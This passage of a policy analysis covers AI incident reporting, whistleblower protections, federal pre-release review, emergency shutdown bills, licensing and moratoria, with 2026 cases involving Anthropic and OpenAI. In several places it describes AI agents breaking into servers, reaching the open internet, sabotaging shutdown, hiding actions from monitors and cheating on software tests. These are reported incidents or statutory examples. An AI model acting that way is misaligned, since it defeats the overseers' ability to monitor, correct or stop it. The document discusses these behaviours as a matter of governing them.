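Reports from other people also help. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, and Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. But victims often can't recognise what has happened to them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for weeks without knowing that an AI had written it.

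ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects more broadly that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Supporters can reply that the law was meant as a beginning. Ziosi describes it as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims, but so far the verification is much less developed.

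### Secrets and overload

A report can contain dangerous information. A description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them, and an account of how an AI agent broke into a server would help the next attacker if the owner had not yet fixed the flaw. An office that collects such reports from every leading developer is an obvious target for spies.

California limits who can see developers' reports. Only staff who need to know may see the reports on internal use, and the emergency office must weigh trade secrets and security before it shares incident reports with legislators or other agencies. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even legislators may receive redacted copies. These precautions are sensible, but they also keep useful warnings from other developers, who may be making the same mistake in the same kind of test.

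A published report can be useful without revealing much. Anthropic described its four kinds of incident without naming the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A regulator could issue similar notices once the affected party has repaired the fault. It could also collect only a summary of the most sensitive technical records and leave the records themselves with the company, where cleared inspectors can read them.

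Too many reports could be as unhelpful as too few. If Anthropic had sent officials all 9.2 million transcripts its filter picked out, one person reading a transcript every minute would have needed about 77 working years to read them all. Companies therefore have to filter before they report, and their filters determine what the government sees. Ziosi counts the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

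The usual remedy for too many reports is to set different deadlines for different incidents. A company could report a break-in or an attempt to disable monitoring within days, and list minor cases, such as an unwanted form, in a quarterly table. Officials would still see whether the minor cases were becoming more common. California currently has the opposite problem. It defines incidents so narrowly that officials are unlikely to receive too many reports.

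### Penalties and the incentive to look

Penalties can make a company less willing to investigate itself. Suppose its managers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a thorough search of their logs would turn up a reportable incident, and that reporting it would lose them $50 million in business and lawsuits. The search then has an expected cost of $5 million, plus staff time. If they don't search, they discover nothing, so a reporting duty that begins at discovery never applies.

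A larger fine for failing to report would stop some companies from hiding what they find, but it would also discourage them from looking. It would be better to penalise a company for failing to search and to treat it leniently when it reports promptly. American aviation has long offered similar leniency. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

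SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek penalties if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so one that promises little monitoring has to do little to comply with it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that their managers would rather not look for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal,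 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments excluded contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. An engineer who maintains the test servers may be the first to notice an agent reaching the internet, but may have no formal responsibility for safety and so no protection. The EU's whistleblower rules, which extend to breaches of the AI Act, protect contractors as well as employees.

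"Illusion" is somewhat too strong, because California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But it offers much less protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. The state decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. An engineer outside the safety staff who had warned officials about it in July therefore could not have relied on SB 53 for protection, and would have needed grounds to believe that OpenAI had broken some other law.

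## Reviewing a model before release and ordering one to stop

A reporting duty requires a company to tell officials that a model may be dangerous, but the company still decides what to do about it. A government that wants a say in that decision needs powers over the model. It can review the model before release, with or without the power to block it, and issue an emergency order against a model already in use.

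The clearest difference between these powers and a licence is what happens when officials do nothing.

| Power | If officials do nothing | If officials object |
|---|---|---|
| Review with no power to block | The company can release the model | The company can still release it |
| Review with a power to block | The company can release the model | The company must hold it back, but can usually appeal |
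| Licence | The company cannot release the model | The company cannot release it |
| Emergency order | The model keeps running | The company must restrict it or shut it down |

If models need a licence before release, an understaffed office's backlog keeps safe models off the market, whereas if the office must step in to block a release, dangerous models get through because nobody examined them in time. A review with no power to block relies on persuasion, which may be enough if the testers find a fault that the company missed and wants to fix.

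### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a review with no power to block. According to its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
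3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. A company could offer a week, or no access at all. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the review as lasting up to a month before public release, but the public may get the model later than those partners do.

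The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological virus. The order also doesn't say which officials would test a submitted model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) led the design of the process, while the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, was only consulted. The NSA is well placed to judge which hacking skills matter, but outsiders cannot check its classified results.

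An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks. The final text also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The order could not have created one anyway. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress.

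The order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed framework. They finished on 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House also withheld the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain this information. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret on 13 October, so it was unclear which models were covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

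Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read the review framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that know the procedure can plan their releases around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

### How voluntary the review became

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

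Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had told the company they acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and considered the weakness minor and also present in other companies' models. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

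On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. A wider release followed only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion in June.

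In July, an official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is legally correct, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 without waiting. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best models overnight has a strong reason to wait. Informal pressure is also harder to challenge in court than a licence refusal, because a company that has agreed to a request has nothing to appeal.

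### Bills that would let the government say no

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want Congress to make review compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI systems. Unlike under the June order, a company that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its model.

A government can require companies to have a model evaluated before release without requiring the model to pass. A company could then deploy a model that does badly, although it would have to explain to customers and courts why it ignored the findings. If the model must pass, the evaluation becomes a licensing test, and someone must decide what counts as a pass.

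The senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill has not become law.

In separate Senate negotiations, the majority leader, John Thune, worked with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that they were discussing three main elements. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would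 lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

The negotiators published no text. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) identified the main dispute as who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. The dispute matters because officials need evidence to block a model, and if the company supplies all of it, they will seldom have grounds to object.

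The American advocacy group ARI joined a broad coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards and opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

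Other legislators have since gone further. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system by requiring approval before release. Schatz and Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board is milder, with a 45-day access rule. None of these proposals is law, so the voluntary review is still the only federal one in operation.

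### The House "kill switch" bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are promoting a bill that covers models after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would also let the government order them to use that ability.

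The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
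- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's software test, because cheating is easier than fixing the program, is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Officials could not lawfully shut down a major model over one cheating agent, because the order must be proportionate to the incident, but they could easily make the finding that allows them to issue an order.

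The bill is also too narrow because it allows action only after a covered incident has happened. Suppose testers discover that a model on sale can design a dangerous virus. If nobody has yet used it for that and the model has hidden nothing, there is no covered incident and no power to act. For the same reason, the bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, which followed the discovery of a weakness in a model's safeguards.

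An order can last indefinitely. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued it to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the technology, the minimum for the bill to apply, 25 days of fines at the maximum would equal a year of that revenue. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a single model, or $20 million a day, could lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. The stronger threat to such a company is a court injunction, which the Attorney General could seek.

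The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more FLOP, so the threshold in FLOP will rise automatically, though the secretary must review the definition every year.

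Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, and it has not become law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to the Hugging Face attack. However, the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may help explain why the bill fits that case poorly.

### Compensation, and proposals for Britain

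The Gladstone plan, by Harris and colleagues, also proposed emergency powers but added compensation for companies that received unjustified orders. The kill switch bill has no such provision. Compensation would make companies less likely to resist a sensible order and make officials consider an order's cost before issuing it.

Deciding when an order was unjustified is difficult. Suppose officials have reason to believe there is a 5% chance that a model is about to cause a disaster. Shutting it down may be the right decision, even though no disaster would have happened in 19 out of 20 such cases. If the government must compensate the company whenever the danger turns out not to be real, it will usually have to pay, even when it acted well. If it pays only when officials acted unreasonably, the company bears the losses from most false alarms. The first rule is fairer to companies, and taxpayers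 benefit from the precaution, but it could make a cautious official wait too long. A fund set aside in advance would reduce that pressure.

The Gladstone plan leaves emergency powers to Congress in the plan's second stage, which begins around the fourth year. This is an odd gap, because the permanent safeguards would not yet exist during the interim stage. Officials would have contingency plans for an emergency but not the legal power to carry them out.

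In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, has proposed that the government prepare emergency powers for AI. Ministers already have a power of last resort under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit almost any activity, presumably including running a particular model. They lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them.

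These time limits are better than anything in the American bill. But ministers can use the Act only if an emergency has begun or is about to begin, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough. A model that had evaded its developer's monitoring without hurting anyone might not qualify. The Act also doesn't require companies to keep a working shutdown mechanism or name someone who can be reached at any hour. Those duties have to be in place before an emergency, and the need for them is the best argument for a law written specifically for AI. Even under such a law, a British order could stop a model from running or being sold in Britain, but it couldn't force an American company to shut the model down in the United States.

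### What existing American statutes allow

The June order against Anthropic shows how broadly the government can apply an existing statute. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order's most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world from a product.

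An essay from the Harvard Law Review raised a more basic doubt about whether a company exports anything when someone abroad uses its AI model, since the model's weights stay on the company's servers. If it doesn't, the department had much less authority than it assumed. The withdrawal of the order after 18 days left the question open.

Even if export law applies, it is a poor emergency power because it concerns foreigners and gives officials no direct way to protect Americans from a model used by other Americans. It stopped Fable 5 in the United States only because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for all users.

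Other American emergency statutes are an even worse fit:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come largely from abroad, which would be hard to argue about a model built in San Francisco.
- The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting duty, also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It is mainly a law for getting companies to produce things.
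- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it for telephone and radio networks, and using it on a data centre would affect far more than one model.

In the European Union, the AI Office can already restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act. In the United States, officials would have to either rely on a statute that fits the situation poorly or make a request that the company could refuse.

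### Four hard cases

An order to stop a model could hurt its users, and hospitals are the clearest example. Suppose several hundred hospitals use a hosted model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and the same model has been caught hiding its actions from monitors elsewhere. If the company switches it off immediately, some patients may receive the wrong drugs. The June executive order makes such cases more likely, because it encourages federal agencies to give rural hospitals and local utilities access to covered models for cyber defence.

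The kill switch bill partly addresses this. When officials write the rules, they must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. When they issue an order, the company must notify users where practicable. But the order itself only has to be proportionate to the incident, and that clause doesn't require officials to weigh the harm of the shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also noted the concern about business continuity. A better order would immediately cut off the model's ability to act on other computers, but let hospitals keep using it to check prescriptions for a few days while they switch to another system, which they would need to have arranged in advance.

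These powers largely don't cover models with public weights. Allen describes the August framework as covering models whose code is not public, and the order's timetable depends on a stage when only trusted partners have the model, which a developer who publishes weights may not have. The kill switch bill applies only to companies that offer a model as a hosted service or through similar means, so it would not cover a developer who only published the files. Officials could still order a large cloud company to stop running the model for its customers, if that company met the revenue threshold. This would make large-scale misuse less convenient, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who ran the model on their own chips.

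A model that never leaves the company falls outside both the order and the kill switch bill, for different reasons. The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so a model kept for internal use has no date to count from. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only companies that earn at least $500 million from technology they offer to others. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was being tested and earned nothing. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents were on the open internet, but the revenue condition would still be difficult to meet.

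ARI's coalition asked Congress to require examination before internal as well as external deployment. For internal deployment, a practical rule would be to require the review before a model first acts on the developer's code, networks or research without a person approving each step. The developer could still run experiments in isolation before the review.

The fourth case is a false alarm. An order is worth issuing, roughly, if

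*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *d*,

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *r* is the share of the harm that the order would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is the daily cost of the shutdown and *d* is its length in days. Suppose officials see a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage, and a shutdown would prevent half of it. The order is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $250 million. If the shutdown costs the company and its customers $50 million a day, it is justified for five days. These numbers are invented, and deaths are harder to price than damage, but the calculation shows why an order should be short. After a few days of investigation, officials should know much more about *p* and can renew the order or drop it.

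The June order lasted 18 days, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it was a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the weakness minor. The government may have had evidence it could not publish, but it didn't publish even a general account of the threat or of what Anthropic had to fix. Without one, other companies can learn very little about how to avoid a similar order.

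### Delay, abuse and the cost of having no power

Reviews slow companies down, and critics fear that China will benefit. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. For scale, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A 30-day review amounts to a seventh to a quarter of that lead, while the 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken up three-sevenths to three-quarters.

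This overstates the loss, because a company can continue to train its next model during a review. It loses a month of sales and customer feedback. Meanwhile, defenders gain a month to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, which was a main purpose of giving trusted partners early access. A 30-day review therefore seems a modest burden for models with strong hacking abilities, provided it ends after 30 days. The delay is much harder to justify if officials can extend it informally, because a company then can't plan around it.

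Abuse of power is a more serious objection. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, which might start with safety and later extend to what a model may say about politics. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. Voters might never find out if the framework were secret.

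There were already grounds in June to suspect that the order against Anthropic was vindictive. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic's models when others reportedly had the same weakness. But OpenAI had to limit its own release two weeks later, which suggests that officials were worried about strong models generally. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Outsiders, however, could not have told a legitimate order from a vindictive one.

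The think tank still wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Court review is probably the most valuable of these, if a judge can see the classified evidence within days. An override would be too slow to help a company whose product is offline, though it might discourage a president from abusing the power repeatedly. An expiry date would help more than either against an official who prefers not to decide, because the order would lapse unless someone defended it.

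Refusing to create the power also has drawbacks. If a company won't withdraw a dangerous model, officials without a statute must either let it run or use some other law. They may well use another law, as they did in June, when the resulting directive was secret, aimed at foreigners and open to legal doubt. Just Security wrote that the Commerce Department might have had no alternative to such one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. The lack of a statute therefore did little to protect Anthropic from an improper directive.

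In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its support weakens the claim that the industry opposes a power regulators want, but it doesn't show that the rules would suit smaller developers.

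## Licensing pauses and moratoria

A pause applies to every company doing a certain kind of work, including those that have done nothing wrong, whereas an emergency order stops one company's model. Supporters of a pause usually believe that nobody yet knows how to make the next generation of models safe, in which case examining the models one by one would not help much.

At least five different policies go by the name of "pause":

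| Policy | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on new licences | New activity of the licensed kind, such as large training runs | Activity that already has a licence | The authority starts granting licences again |
| Standstill until a regulator exists | Development of advanced models | Work on smaller models and, presumably, the use of existing products | The regulator has staff and rules |
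| Ceiling on training compute | New training runs above the ceiling | Smaller runs and the use of existing models | Governments raise or remove the ceiling |
| Halt to building data centres | Construction and upgrades | Existing data centres, including any training in them | A new law or a fixed date |
| Agreed slowing of the pace | Nothing entirely, but each new generation arrives later | Development at the agreed speed | The agreement expires or a party leaves it |

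### How licensing would work

An authority can pause licensing only if it already issues licences. The United States has no federal licence for training or releasing an AI model, so Congress would have to create one first or ban the activity with a moratorium. A moratorium is quicker, but a licensing system makes a pause much easier to run because the authority already has a legal definition of the activity, a list of the companies doing it and inspectors who would notice if one of them continued during the pause.

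ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence, including a training licence that developers would need for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To apply, a developer would set out the model's intended use, its plans for managing the risks of development and deployment, and its procedure for shutting the model down if the risk became unacceptable.

Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, as banks do. A developer without a training licence would then struggle to rent enough chips.

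The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare what each product is for and which sectors will use it, and a medical product would still need approval from medical regulators. ControlAI wants to prevent a developer from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use. A new product would get automatic approval if it closely resembled a licensed one and added no significant abilities.

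The effect of a pause would depend on which licence the regulator stopped granting. A pause on training licences would prevent new frontier models but leave existing ones in use. A pause on compute licences would stop the supply of large data centres from growing, but owners could keep training models in existing centres. A pause on application licences would do almost nothing to reduce the main dangers, because it would block new products for hospitals and law firms while frontier training continued.

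The regulator would also have to decide whether a pause covers renewals. If a compute licence lasts a year and a renewal counts as a new licence, a pause of more than a year would eventually close every large data centre in the country. A pause meant only to stop growth should therefore exempt renewals on unchanged terms.

ControlAI's scheme has no separate check on a finished model before anyone uses it, although its AI Security Board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Nuclear regulation has such a check. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the builder of an American reactor needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. A similar arrangement for AI would let a government pause training or deployment separately.

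### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a standstill until a regulator exists. They announced their bill on 3 September but did not introduce it that day. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the legislation as "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet public. News outlets gave different dates for the bill, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September.

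The sponsors released the bill's text on 23 September, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives as the date of introduction. Roll Call reported that the bill still had no number that afternoon, so it may have formally entered the congressional record later.

The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they had announced and the text released on 23 September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also included any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. In the released text, as Stan describes it, the first kind of system must exceed human performance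 in most domains or tasks.

The change in wording matters because the first definition might have permanently banned a product that had just gone on sale. Many researchers would call a system artificial general intelligence if it merely matched people across a broad range of tasks. Axios reported that, on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify.

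The later definition is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with. The strongest models may already beat an average adult at most written tasks, though beating the leading specialist in every field is much harder. A developer needs to know which standard applies before it starts training, because the bill would require the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

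The bill may also ban much more than superintelligence. Roll Call reported a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. If these characteristics trigger a ban, it could cover most capable chatbots, since nearly all of them can write a message that would deceive someone. The characteristics are much more reasonable as warning signs that lead to closer inspection.

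The temporary pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that much computing costs about $14 million, so the pause would affect many companies besides the richest. Casar stressed that the pause would not cover all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Since the pause applies to development, customers could presumably keep using existing models. But developers often fix weaknesses in a model's safeguards by training it further. If that counts as development, the pause would leave known weaknesses in place, so the law should exempt such repairs.

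According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This is a poor condition for ending it. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or a president could try to end it early by declaring a handful of officials to be a full staff. Even a willing government might need years to meet the condition. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, but its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014. A better clause would set an end date and require a vote of Congress to extend the pause.

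After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. A later government could pause this licensing system in the narrower sense.

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would force it to dissolve.

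One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a developer could exceed the legal limit by accident, because it often can't tell what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that the developer intended to exceed the limit, or at least knew of a serious risk that it would. The law should also protect a company that discovers it has exceeded the limit, stops and tells the authorities. Otherwise, its managers would have a strong reason to hide the result.

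According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Its supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Some people who share the sponsors' fears are hesitant, however. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers but called for "a more measured approach".

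### Halting the construction of data centres

Sanders had already proposed another kind of pause in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214. It went to the Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing the bill.

The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including finishing half-built sites. The definition in the U.S. Senate text covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts if its racks can each draw at least 20 kilowatts or its equipment uses liquid cooling.

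Under the bill, existing data centres could keep using the chips they already had, and even a fairly small data centre can train a large model. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, 20 megawatts can power roughly 14,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks. The bill would therefore slow the growth of AI, but it would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model next month.

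The federal moratorium would also be very difficult to end. Congress would have to pass laws that ensure federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains from AI with workers, prevent job losses, and keep data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Legislators could agree about safety and still leave the halt in place for years because they disagreed about wages. New York's halt on construction, by contrast, lasts one year, so builders have a date to plan around.

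Polling helps to explain why politicians like this kind of pause. Cappelletti cites a survey by the AP-NORC Center and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. This is not evidence of support for a pause on training, because someone may object to a data centre's use of water and have no view on superintelligence.

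### MIRI's draft agreement

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs from 10²² FLOP upward. At the same chip prices as before, the computing for a run at the ceiling would cost about $1.4 million, and for a run at the monitoring threshold about $14,000. Many university groups can afford a $14,000 run, so officials would supervise a good deal of ordinary research.

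The ceiling applies to new training, so people could keep using today's AI, and companies could still run existing models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the factory onward. A country that refused to take part could face sanctions, and the coalition would be prepared to disrupt an attempt to build superintelligence.

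The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful abilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also expect industry and financial markets to suffer, and warn that authoritarian governments might find ways to exploit the system. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

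They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer a staged version that builds up to it. The early stages are more useful to a government planning interim measures, because locating chips and tracking new ones would help enforce almost any later rule.

### Pacing the frontier

In 2026, AI companies and policy researchers began to discuss "pacing the frontier". Under this approach, the leading developers would keep building stronger models but slow down together as they approached dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. For example, they might agree to wait a minimum time between model generations or to cap how much larger each training run could be than the last.

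Some supporters of a pause think it should not begin yet. They argue that recent models have done more good than harm and have taught researchers how advanced systems behave, so governments should wait to slow development until the risk outweighs the value of what researchers learn. This makes sense only if officials can recognise that point when it comes and have an agreement ready by then.

An ordinary treaty would probably take too long. Governments needed about three years to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and almost two more to bring it into force. The United States and China could instead begin with a rough interim deal and check it with the satellites, spies, inspectors and export records they already have. Engineers could develop better verification methods while the deal was in force. A rough deal is easier to cheat on, but cheating matters less when each side has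 promised only to slow down.

The heads of two leading AI companies have offered conditional support for a pause, but their statements don't commit either company to act first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites both statements, which date from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

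Earlier promises were also conditional. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, if they outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to act on them. That is slightly overstated, because OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack. However, each company still decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

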